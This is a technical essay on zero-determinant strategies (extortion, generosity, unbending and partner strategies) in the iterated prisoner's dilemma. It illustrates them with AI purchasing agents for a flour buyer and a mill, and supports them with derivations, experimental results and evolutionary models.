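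The four outcomes form a Markov chain. After a CC week, the next week is also CC with probability p_CC·q_CC, and it is DC with probability (1 − p_CC)·q_CC. The other fourteen chances follow in the same way, and together they make up a four-by-four matrix M. Over a long relationship each outcome takes up a stable share of the weeks. Write these shares as v = (v_CC, v_CD, v_DC, v_DD). Another week leaves them unchanged, so vM = v. The buyer's and the mill's average payoffs are

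s_X = 3v_CC + 5v_DC + v_DD and s_Y = 3v_CC + 5v_CD + v_DD.

Subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry of M gives a matrix M − I for which v(M − I) = 0. Cramer's rule, a standard result about such matrices, then gives the four shares, up to a common factor, as three-by-three determinants taken from the first three columns of M − I. Expanding a four-by-four determinant down its last column uses the same four small determinants. So for any four numbers f, one for each outcome, the average of f over the long run is proportional to the determinant of those three columns with f added as a fourth. Adding the first column to the second and to the third leaves the determinant unchanged and gives this array:

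| Last week | Both agents' probabilities | Buyer's only | Mill's only | Chosen numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p_CC·q_CC − 1 | p_CC − 1 | q_CC − 1 | f_CC |
| **CD** | p_CD·q_DC | p_CD − 1 | q_DC | f_CD |
| **DC** | p_DC·q_CD | p_DC | q_CD − 1 | f_DC |
| **DD** | p_DD·q_DD | p_DD | q_DD | f_DD |

The buyer's agent has complete control of the second column, and a determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. Let f be a combination of the two sides' payoffs, αS_X + βS_Y + γ, where S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) and S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1) list the payoffs in the four outcomes. If the buyer's agent chooses probabilities that make the second column a multiple of f, the determinant is zero, and so

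αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0

whatever the mill's agent does.

This result can also be shown without determinants. If we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, each entry in the second column is the buyer's chance of cooperating next week minus its cooperation this week. The buyer's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall for ever, so these changes must average zero in the long run, against any counterpart. If the buyer's agent makes the changes proportional to a combination of the payoffs, that combination must average zero too.

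Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out many relations. For instance, the buyer's agent cannot fix its own average payoff, but it can fix the mill's at any value from 1 to 3. If it plays (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the mill averages exactly 2 whatever the mill's agent does.

### Three times the gain

For extortion, the buyer's agent forces the relation

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Take χ = 3. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the buyer's payoffs in the four outcomes are (2, −1, 4, 0) and the mill's are (2, 4, −1, 0). The buyer's minus three times the mill's is (−4, −13, 7, 0), and the second column has to be a multiple of this. Any positive multiple up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson take the middle of that range, 1/26, which makes the column (−2/13, −1/2, 7/26, 0). Adding 1 to the first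 two entries gives the strategy

(11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

The buyer's agent cooperates about 85% of the time after a week of mutual cooperation, half the time after a week in which only the mill's agent defected, about 27% of the time after a week in which only the buyer's agent defected, and never after a week of mutual defection.

If the mill's agent always cooperates, only CC and DC weeks occur. The buyer's agent leaves CC with probability 2/13 and DC with probability 7/26, so in the long run CC takes up 7/11 of the weeks and DC the other 4/11. The buyer averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the mill averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11, as the relation requires. Compared with mutual cooperation, the buyer gains 0.73 a week and the mill loses 1.09, so the combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.64.

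Cooperating every week is still the mill's best reply. Its agent cannot change the linear relation between the two payoffs, only where on the line they fall, and full cooperation gives both sides the most the line allows. The table shows the payoffs under other extortion factors when the mill's agent cooperates every week.

| Extortion factor χ | Buyer | Mill | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
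| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

A factor of χ = 2 gives the same payoffs as paying late every fourth week. Tit-for-tat is the special case χ = 1. As χ grows, the mill's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero, which limits how much a buyer can sensibly demand.

Press and Dyson prove that the mill's agent cannot break the relation by using a longer memory, because against a memory-one player any longer-memory strategy earns exactly what some memory-one strategy would. They also prove that changing strategy every week does not help. The possibility that the relationship will end does limit the buyer, because a player can enforce fewer relations as the future counts for less (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025, *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*). At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, to enforce a factor of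 χ the buyer must defect in the first round, and the continuation probability must be at least (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1). For χ = 3 the threshold is 9/13, or about 0.69, well below the weekly flour order's 0.98.

### What extortion earns against other rules

The 3.73 figure assumes a counterpart that adapts to the extortion, does not recognise it, and cannot refuse or leave. Under those conditions, a delegate loyal to its principal apparently ought to extort, since 3.73 is more than 3. But many counterparts do not adapt at all. The next table gives long-run averages for the χ = 3 strategy against six fixed rules, along with what the buyer would have earned by playing tit-for-tat.

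| Mill's rule | Extorting buyer | Mill | Buyer playing tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.62 | 1.54 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The same extortionate strategy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extorting buyer outscores the mill in the first three rows, but it earns more than tit-for-tat would only against unconditional cooperation.

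When an extortioner plays tit-for-tat, both payoffs fall to 1 because tit-for-tat forces the two long-run payoffs to be equal, and equal payoffs satisfy s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1) only if both are 1. The extortioner defects after some week of mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat retaliates. Eventually both defect in the same week, and neither cooperates again. If both start by cooperating, this takes about nine weeks on average. Two extortioners do no better, since each enforces a gain three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes them as holding each other "down to surplus zero". A delegate often meets copies of itself, so this is a serious weakness whether or not extortion could survive in an evolving population.

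Early commentary overlooked most of this. On Edge, the writer William Poundstone wrote that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, called the mathematics astounding but objected that it did not overturn Axelrod's results, because those results rest on total points and an extortioner wins individual matches with low totals. He cited a tournament of about twenty strategies, run by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, in which an extortionate strategy with χ = 2 came second in matches won and second to last in points.

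Shulman is right about tournaments, but he also acknowledges that extortion can succeed against a single opponent that learns. A purchasing agent that deals with one supplier for years may face such an opponent, so tournament scores cannot determine whether the agent should extort that supplier.

A simple illustration shows how many counterparts would have to give in. Imagine that every supplier's agent either always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat, and let c be the share that always cooperates. Extortion with χ = 3 averages (41/11)c + (1 − c), while tit-for-tat averages 3 against everyone. Extortion is ahead only if

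c > 22/30, or about 73%.

A larger demand lowers the threshold, but never below 60%. These percentages describe an imaginary market and are not estimates of any real one. Even in this market, extortion is never the best rule, because always defecting averages 1 + 4c. That is more than extortion averages for any c above zero, and more than tit-for-tat averages once c passes one half. If 80% of suppliers cooperated unconditionally, a buyer would average 3 by reciprocating, 3.18 by extorting and 4.2 by always defecting.

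### Counterparts that learn

Extortion's main advantage over plain defection is against counterparts that change their behaviour. A supplier's agent that learns from experience will stop cooperating with a buyer that always defects. If the buyer extorts instead, the same agent learns that cooperating more often raises its own score.

Press and Dyson considered an opponent that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own payoff and never considers that the other player might change, which they call an evolutionary player. In their numerical trials, one player kept to a fixed extortion factor of 5 while the other improved its score in small steps. Every trial ended with the maximum extortionate payoffs, about 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the evolutionary player. According to Press and Dyson, the extortioner does not need to watch the opponent while it adapts.

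They did not prove that this always happens. *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) proves that against an extortionate strategy, every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising leads to the maximum for both players, as long as the learner does not stop while it could still improve. A learner that improves step by step therefore cannot get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves and that leaves the extortioner with much less than the maximum. The proof requires T + S to lie between 2P and 2R, which holds for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

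This is a strong result for a delegate facing simple learning software, such as an ordering system that tries small changes in its terms and keeps those that raise its margin. It guarantees that the software will eventually learn to cooperate, but not how soon. Until the mill's agent does, the buyer may earn less than the 3 a week that reciprocity would have brought from the start.

### Recognising an extortioner

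A counterpart that considers why the buyer behaves as it does can also refuse to cooperate, lowering its own payoff in the hope that the buyer will demand less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

The mill's agent must notice extortion before it can refuse it. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) points out that no single selfish move identifies an extortioner, because the pattern appears only over many rounds. Software that keeps records should find the pattern easier to spot. Over a year, a mill that always cooperates with the χ = 3 strategy can expect about five runs of late payments, each lasting nearly four weeks on average. A running count of late payments, like the one that guards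 against repeated faults, would flag this within a few months. The agent could also estimate the buyer's four probabilities from the log and check them for the exact algebraic relation that extortion requires (*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*), but that would take much more data.

Extortion can succeed even when the other player recognizes it. If the mill's agent knows that the buyer's rule is fixed, resisting gains it nothing within the relationship. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested this with a related game in which the first player decides whether to trust the second, who can exploit that trust. The second player could keep an advantage by cooperating often, but not always, so that trust was still worthwhile. When the first players saw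 how often their current partner had cooperated, 10 of 29 second players earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them. In a version where the second players instead chose a fixed rule in advance, 17 of 29 did. When the first players saw only their partner's last move, none of the second players did.

Publishing a delegate's rule could therefore make extortion more effective by convincing counterparts that the rule will not change, but it would also let them identify and avoid that delegate.

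### People facing extortioners

Hilbe and colleagues tested how people respond to an extortioner. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers did not tell them how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. Two programs were extortionate, one strongly (χ = 3, with cooperation probabilities of (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0)) and one mildly (χ = 1.5). The other two were generous, meaning they bore more of the loss than the student did when play fell short of mutual cooperation. Against all four programs, a student would earn the most by cooperating in every round.

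The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, but less than the generous programs. With the payoffs rescaled to 5, 3, 1 and 0, the programs' average earnings per round were 1.92 for strong extortion, 2.08 for mild extortion, 2.35 for mild generosity and 2.37 for strong generosity. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated.

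Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 a round and cost the program about €0.029. Students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated. This is evidence against the explanation that they lacked time to find the best reply to extortion. More than half said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, also casts doubt on selfish learning as a full explanation of how people adapt.

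*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger experiment, with 256 students and the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies. The researchers varied the two conditions they suspected of holding extortion back. Half the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Within each group, the researchers told half the students that they faced a fixed computer program and the rest only that they faced a fixed opponent.

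Extortion earned more than generosity only against students who played 500 rounds and knew they faced a program. Against them, it averaged 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for generosity. Those students cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first hundred rounds and 76% of the last hundred. Against students who did not know they faced a program, generosity earned more in both the 60-round and 500-round games. The two strategies earned about the same against students who knew but played only 60 rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to learn how a randomising opponent behaves.

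Even in its best case, extortion averaged 2.94, slightly less than the 3 from steady mutual cooperation. It averaged more than 3 only late in the game, with 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. Two firms that trade weekly would need almost ten years to play 500 rounds, while agents that deal every hour would need three weeks. Neither experiment included tit-for-tat, so they don't show whether extortion would have earned more than tit-for-tat against the same people.

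People can also be the extortioners. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had students play 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In pairs without a bonus, players cooperated in 55% of rounds and none appeared to extort. In pairs with a bonus, cooperation fell to 35%, and many of those who won it played much like extortioners. They refused to cooperate more when their partners resisted and, not counting the bonus, earned less than the generous players in the pairs without one. An agent selected or rewarded for beating its counterparts may likewise learn to extort, even when this loses its user money. Users may also choose such agents deliberately. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas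 through extortion* reports that people tend to elect representatives who extort other groups.

### A counterpart that can leave

In all of these experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, the victim had to keep playing the same opponent. Wang and colleagues note that their students could have avoided extortion only if they had been able to leave the game. A flour mill can usually leave, since it has other customers.

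The option to leave limits what the buyer can demand. Suppose the mill could average 2.5 a week elsewhere, after the cost of finding a new customer. Its agent should then leave any buyer that offers less. To keep the mill, the buyer can use an extortion factor of at most about 1.56, which earns the buyer 3.33. If the mill could replace the buyer at no cost with one that reciprocates, its outside option would be 3, and the buyer could not extort anything.

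A history of extortion also makes it harder to keep partners. Becks and Milinski asked players how much they would like to play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average score of 2.0, while extortioners received 5.1 where only one player could win the bonus.

The opposite happens when the extortioner is the one who can go elsewhere. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that 13 of the 29 players who could replace their partner used that power to extort. These extortioners earned an average of 27.1 cents, and their partners earned 16.1. When players with the same power did not extort, both they and their partners averaged 22.1 cents. So the argument for extortion is strongest for an agent acting for a large customer of small suppliers.

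### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

A mill that can't leave can still choose a rule that makes extortion unprofitable. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if an extortioner that faces it earns less the more it demands. The extortioner's best reply is then to lower χ to 1 and accept an even split. (They also require that the multiple chosen in building the extortionate strategy, such as the 1/26 above, make no difference to the payoffs.)

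For example, suppose the mill's agent plays (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). This zero-determinant strategy makes the mill's shortfall from 3 twice the buyer's. Since each side now forces a linear relation, the payoffs must lie where the two lines cross, at

s_X = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

Against the unbending mill, the buyer earns an average of 3 when χ = 1, 2.33 when χ = 2 and 2.2 when χ = 3. Against a mill that always cooperated, raising χ from 1 to 3 would raise the buyer's average from 3 to 3.73. A buyer's agent that adjusts χ to earn as much as possible therefore learns to extort an unconditional cooperator but to treat the unbending mill fairly. The mill's agent still cooperates fully with a buyer that reciprocates, so it gives up nothing in an ordinary relationship.

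Chen and Fu show that a zero-determinant strategy is unbending whenever its baseline, the payoff at which the two sides are level, is above the payoff for mutual defection. The trained memory-one strategy (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which came tenth in Harper and colleagues' tournament, is also unbending. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* calls it the PSO Gambler, after the optimisation method that produced it. A buyer using χ = 3 averages only about 1.91 against it. Win-stay lose-shift is unbending only when T + S is less than 2P, a condition that *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes as more adversarial. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this condition, and an extortioner facing win-stay lose-shift at those payoffs gains by demanding more.

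An unbending player does worse than one that gives in if the buyer does not adapt. Against a fixed factor of 3, the unbending mill in the example averages 1.4 a week, when it could have had 1.91 by giving in. The buyer loses three times as much from the mill's resistance, 1.53 a week, but that benefits the mill only if the buyer's agent responds by demanding less. Chen and Fu also modelled two players that adapt at different speeds. They found that the unbending player could still bring about fair cooperation even when it learned quickly, provided it kept some of its resistance. If several months of resistance change nothing, the mill's agent has good reason to tell its principal, who may be able to renegotiate the contract or find another customer.

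## Generous strategies and survival in populations

The rule that makes extorting the mill unprofitable, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), is a generous strategy. Game theorists use the word in a narrow sense. A zero-determinant strategy is generous if it forces the relation

R − s_X = χ(R − s_Y), with χ > 1,

where s_X is the average payoff of the player using it and s_Y is the counterpart's. Extortion gives its user the larger share of any gain above mutual defection. Generosity gives its user the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. If the mill's agent uses χ = 2 and the buyer averages half a point less than 3, the mill averages a full point less. If the buyer cooperates every week, both get 3.

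The probabilities come from the same construction as before. Subtracting 3 from each payoff gives (0, −3, 2, −2) for the mill and (0, 2, −3, −2) for the buyer across the four outcomes. Subtracting twice the buyer's values from the mill's gives (0, −7, 8, 2). Dividing these by 8 and then adding 1 to the first two entries gives the probabilities (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4).

When a relationship may end, the opening move can decide whether a rule is generous or extortionate. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) gives an example for a continuation probability of 4/5. An agent that plays (1, 1/8, 3/4, 0) is generous if it opens by cooperating and extortionate if it opens by defecting, with χ = 2 in both cases. Two copies of the generous agent earn 3 a round, and two copies of the extortionate one earn 1.

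### Generosity, forgiveness and kindness

A strategy can be forgiving without being generous, because forgiveness concerns its next move and generosity concerns how its long-run payoff compares with its counterpart's. Tit-for-tat forgives as soon as its counterpart cooperates, but it is not generous because it splits any shortfall equally with its counterpart. Win-stay lose-shift also recovers quickly from a mistake when it plays a copy of itself. But against an unconditional cooperator, a single accidental defection earns it a payoff of 5, so it keeps defecting until another accident stops it.

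Despite its name, generous tit-for-tat is a borderline case of a generous strategy. In the long run it never earns more than its counterpart, but it keeps the two players' shortfalls from the mutual-cooperation payoff in a fixed ratio only in games where T + S = R + P. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not meet that condition.

Generosity also differs from unconditional cooperation. If the mill cooperates unconditionally, a buyer that always defects gets 5 a week and leaves the mill with 0. If the mill is generous, the buyer can never average more than 3, and it can lower the mill's payoff only by lowering its own. Generosity in this sense does not require kindness. A company that cares only about its own earnings might choose a generous agent because the strategy rewards counterparts for cooperating.

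### What generosity costs

Suppose the buyer's agent always defects and the mill's agent plays the χ = 2 strategy. The mill's agent cooperates with probability 1/8 after a week in which it cooperated alone, and 1/4 after a week of mutual defection. In the long run it cooperates in 2/9 of the weeks. The mill averages 7/9 per week and the buyer averages 5 × 2/9 + 7/9 = 17/9. The mill therefore falls 20/9 short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, twice the buyer's shortfall of 10/9, as χ = 2 requires.

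The mill would have averaged 1 a week by always defecting, so generosity lowers its average by 2/9, to 7/9. No counterpart can push it below that, but generosity also ends disputes that start by accident. The table shows what an agent earns per round when every move, including the counterpart's, has a 1% chance of going wrong.

| Counterpart | Playing generously, χ = 2 | Playing tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
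| Generous, χ = 2 | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.86 | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 0.80 | 1.02 |

Whether generosity is worth its losses to defectors depends mostly on how the cooperative counterparts play. If they all play tit-for-tat, generosity gains about 0.61 a round against them and loses about 0.22 against constant defectors, so it gains overall unless defectors make up more than about 74% of the population. If the cooperative counterparts are already generous, the gain is only 0.03, and generosity loses overall once defectors exceed about 13%. The gain is smaller because one forgiving side is enough to end a dispute, so an agent among generous counterparts can rely on them to forgive.

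A delegate can also stop accepting the loss. At 2/9 of a point a week, the loss would add up to about 12 points over a year of weekly trade, but a mill that has met only defections for two months has no reason to continue.

Unlike a constant defector, people can respond to generosity by cooperating more. When Hilbe and colleagues had students in Kiel and Hamburg play against programs, the students' cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, compared with a rise from 30% to 40% with extortionate programs. The main evidence against generosity comes from a long game in which Wang and colleagues told students that they were playing against a program. In that game, extortion earned more than generosity.

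### Akin's conditions

A mill that wants cooperation to last needs a strategy, generous or not, that protects it. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) calls a strategy good if it opens by cooperating, always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and never lets a counterpart average R (the payoff for mutual cooperation, here 3) or more unless both sides average exactly R. If a counterpart pulls the mill's average below 3, the counterpart's average also falls below 3.

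Two inequalities identify the memory-one strategies that qualify. Suppose the mill's agent plays (1, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), and let v_CD be the share of weeks in which only the mill's agent cooperates, with v_DC and v_DD defined in the same way. The mill's agent stops cooperating only after a CD week, and resumes only after a DC or DD week. Over a long relationship it must stop as often as it resumes, so

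(1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC·v_DC + p_DD·v_DD.

The buyer's average differs from R by

s_Y − R = (T − R)v_CD − (R − S)v_DC − (R − P)v_DD.

Multiplying this by (1 − p_CD) and substituting the balance for v_CD leaves only two terms:

(1 − p_CD)(s_Y − R) = [(T − R)p_DC − (R − S)(1 − p_CD)]v_DC + [(T − R)p_DD − (R − P)(1 − p_CD)]v_DD.

If both brackets are negative, the buyer cannot average more than R. It averages exactly R only if DC and DD weeks make up none of the total, and then CD weeks don't either. The conditions are therefore

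(T − R)p_DC < (R − S)(1 − p_CD) and (T − R)p_DD < (R − P)(1 − p_CD).

At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these conditions become 2p_DC < 3(1 − p_CD) and p_DD < 1 − p_CD. The more likely an agent is to cooperate after being exploited, the lower the limit on its probability of cooperating after it has defected.

| Strategy | 2p_DC < 3(1 − p_CD) | p_DD < 1 − p_CD | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 < 3 | 0 < 1 | Yes |
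| Grim trigger | 0 < 3 | 0 < 1 | Yes |
| Generous, χ = 2 | 2 < 2.63 | 0.25 < 0.88 | Yes |
| PSO Gambler | 0 < 1.44 | 0.12 < 0.48 | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/4 | 2 < 2.25 | 0.25 < 0.75 | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2 = 2 | 0.33 < 0.67 | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 < 3 | 1 = 1 | No |
| Always cooperate | 2 > 0 | 1 > 0 | No |

The equalities matter to a principal. If the mill forgives exactly a third of defections, a buyer that pays late every other week still averages 3, the same as if it always paid on time, but the mill's average drops to 2.17. A buyer that is careless or wants to hurt the mill therefore loses nothing by paying late. If the mill forgives only a quarter of defections, paying late every other week lowers the buyer's average too.

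The label "good" is too favorable for some of these rules. After an accident, grim trigger and the PSO Gambler can both go on taking 5 a week from a buyer that keeps cooperating. Akin's conditions allow this because they limit what the counterpart can earn but not what the strategy's own user takes.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund call the same strategies partners, and extend the conditions to relationships that may end. The extension only adds (1 − δ)/δ to p_DC in one inequality and to p_DD in the other. For the weekly flour order, that term is 1/51. The rule (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) remains a partner as long as δ is above 16/21, or about 0.76. Below δ = 1/2, where even grim trigger fails to deter defection, no memory-one strategy is a partner.

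A rival strategy guarantees its user at least as much as the counterpart, whatever the counterpart does. The conditions are that the agent opens by defecting, always defects after mutual defection, and has δ(p_CD + p_DC) no greater than 1. Always defect and extortion are both rival strategies. Generous strategies, by contrast, are the zero-determinant partner strategies, which never earn their user more than the counterpart gets.

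If the relationship may end, no strategy is both a partner and a rival, because a partner has to open by cooperating and an agent that does so will finish behind a constant defector. This conflict is nearly harmless to a principal, since tit-for-tat finishes at most 5 points behind however long the match, and the average gap per round approaches zero as the match gets longer. In a relationship that never ends, tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival if there are no errors.

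### Recovering from errors without losing ground

Errors make the conflict serious because accidental and deliberate defections look the same. An agent must forgive accidental ones to keep cooperation going, but punish deliberate ones to avoid falling behind.

No memory-one strategy can both avoid falling behind and maintain cooperation with a copy of itself when players sometimes make mistakes. To avoid falling behind, it needs p_DD = 0 and p_CD + p_DC ≤ 1. To maintain cooperation with a copy, it needs p_CC = 1. Suppose one of two such copies defects by mistake. Next week they return to mutual cooperation with probability p_CD·p_DC, or fall into mutual defection with probability (1 − p_CD)(1 − p_DC). The second probability exceeds the first by 1 − p_CD − p_DC, which is never negative. Either state then lasts until the next mistake, so when mistakes are rare, the copies spend at most half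 their time in mutual cooperation.

Some strategies with longer memories can both sustain cooperation with a copy of themselves when errors are rare and prevent a counterpart from ever finishing ahead in the long run. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search for them among all deterministic strategies that remember up to three rounds. No strategy with one round of memory qualifies. With two rounds, 8 of the 65,536 strategies do, and with three, about 7 trillion do, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

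One of these, CAPRI, follows rules that are simple enough to put in a contract:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept one punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a counterpart's defection once.
- Resume cooperation if either side cooperates during mutual defection.
- Defect in every other case.

If the buyer's agent pays late by accident, the mill's agent defects the next week while the buyer's agent cooperates, and in the third week both cooperate. Two weeks of memory would not be enough, because after the mill's agent punished the late payment, the buyer's agent could defect again and the mill's agent would mistake this for a punishment it ought to accept. The buyer's agent would then have defected twice and been punished only once.

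Unlike a generous zero-determinant strategy, CAPRI loses nothing on average to a constant defector, needs no random numbers, and does not depend on the exact payoffs. Its user can also publish it, since a counterpart that knows the rule still cannot finish ahead. But CAPRI handles persistent faults badly. If a software error delays two payments in a row, two CAPRI agents start defecting and continue until another error interrupts them, which takes about fifty weeks on average at a 1% error rate. Murase and Baek also assume that both sides always agree on what happened, an assumption that a missing payment record would violate.

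Firms must calculate a generous strategy from the payoffs, but they rarely know each other's payoffs exactly. Small errors do little damage, because the χ = 2 rule meets Akin's conditions with room to spare. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) identify a more fundamental limit in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*. They prove that if players bear an internal cost whenever they act against their own values, no strategy can force an exact linear relation between the payoffs. A player may still be able to force a one-sided bound, such as a ceiling on the counterpart's payoff, which is the part of generosity that protects the mill.

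### The 2012 tournament

Soon after Press and Dyson's discovery, Stewart and Plotkin introduced a generous zero-determinant strategy in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) and entered it in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. The strategy, which they called ZDGTFT-2, was the same χ = 2 rule, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), and it came first on total points. The extortionate entry that Shulman cited won more matches but finished near the bottom on points. ZDGTFT-2 could hardly win any matches, since in the long run it never earns more than its opponent.

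A tournament of about twenty entrants is weak evidence for any one rule, as people showed by changing the entrants in Axelrod's second tournament. Generosity looks less effective in a larger contest. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* examined 204 strategies and found that those with the most wins behaved extortionately and often ended up in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies did not extort one another, but they did extort many of the weaker entrants. A strategy that is good in Akin's sense can also extort weak opponents without extorting strong ones, as the PSO Gambler does. Generosity helped strategies against strong opponents but lost them easy points against weak ones.

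### Extortion and generosity in evolving populations

Tournaments keep the field fixed. In an evolutionary model, successful strategies spread, so each one increasingly meets copies of itself.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested a coercive zero-determinant strategy that holds its opponent's average payoff at exactly 2. It beats win-stay lose-shift in every long match, by about 2.45 to 2. But two coercive players hold each other to 2, while two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each. Among win-stay lose-shift players, switching to the coercive strategy therefore lowers a player's payoff from 3 to about 2.45, and among coercive players, either strategy earns 2. In the model, the coercive strategy died out from every starting share between 10% and 90%, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave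 the same result. Extortionate players do even worse against each other, averaging 1.

They also found that populations that started with the coercive rule evolved away from it within about 500 generations when random mutations could change any of a strategy's probabilities to any value between 0 and 1. A mutated zero-determinant strategy usually no longer enforces an exact relation between the payoffs.

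A coercive agent could be stable only if it recognised its own kind and cooperated with them while coercing everyone else. Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be brief, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. It might last longer for software agents, since a developer could give its agents a cryptographic signature that others cannot copy.

Extortion can help cooperation emerge. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) models a population in which players compare earnings in random pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. With only constant defectors and win-stay lose-shift available, the population stayed mostly in defection. Adding extortioners helped it move away from defection. In a population of defectors, an extortioner earns the same as a defector, so extortion can become common by chance. Win-stay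 lose-shift can then spread, because it gains from playing extortioners, who gain nothing from playing one another. Tit-for-tat helped cooperation emerge slightly more than extortion did. When players could adopt any memory-one strategy, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which strategies a population keeps once it has them. They call a resident strategy robust if a single newcomer with a different strategy takes over with probability no greater than 1/N, where N is the number of players. That is the chance it would have by luck alone. If payoffs influence copying only weakly, a zero-determinant strategy is robust exactly when it is generous with

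χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit on χ is 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred, approaching but never reaching 2. Suppose a newcomer to a large population cooperates fully with its own copies but falls short of R by d against the residents. Each resident then falls short by χd in those meetings. While the takeover is undecided, the newcomer's payoffs against residents count about twice as much as the residents' payoffs against newcomers. The residents resist the takeover if 2d is at least χd, so χ can be at most 2. By this test, ZDGTFT-2, the tournament winner, is slightly too generous for any finite population.

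Stewart and Plotkin also prove that in any population of more than two, some generous strategy can displace each zero-determinant strategy that does not fully cooperate with itself. In simulations with all memory-one strategies, populations larger than a handful spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Those strategies occupy a tiny part of the whole range, so this can still be a small share of the total time. Populations also spent a lot of time near win-stay lose-shift, even though it is not robust. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund find that win-stay lose-shift prevails when 2R > T + P, a condition that is not met at T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where the two sides are equal.

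### Agents that companies update and users choose

These models were built for animals and people who copy their neighbours. Some of their assumptions carry over to delegates better than others.

Population size is the most misleading parameter. Extortion does well in tiny populations because a player never meets itself, but a company's agents meet their own copies all the time. So if three companies supply every purchasing agent, it is a mistake to treat N as 3 and conclude that extortion can survive. Suppose two of the companies supply agents that play generously with χ = 2, and the third supplies extortioners with χ = 3. When an extortioner meets a generous agent, the extortioner averages 2.2 and the generous agent 1.4. If these were just three individual players, all three would average 2.2. But if the companies are of equal size and their agents meet at random, the extortioner's users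 average (1 + 2.2 + 2.2)/3 = 1.8 and the others' users average (3 + 3 + 1.4)/3 = 2.47. The extortionate product loses customers if customers notice what they earn.

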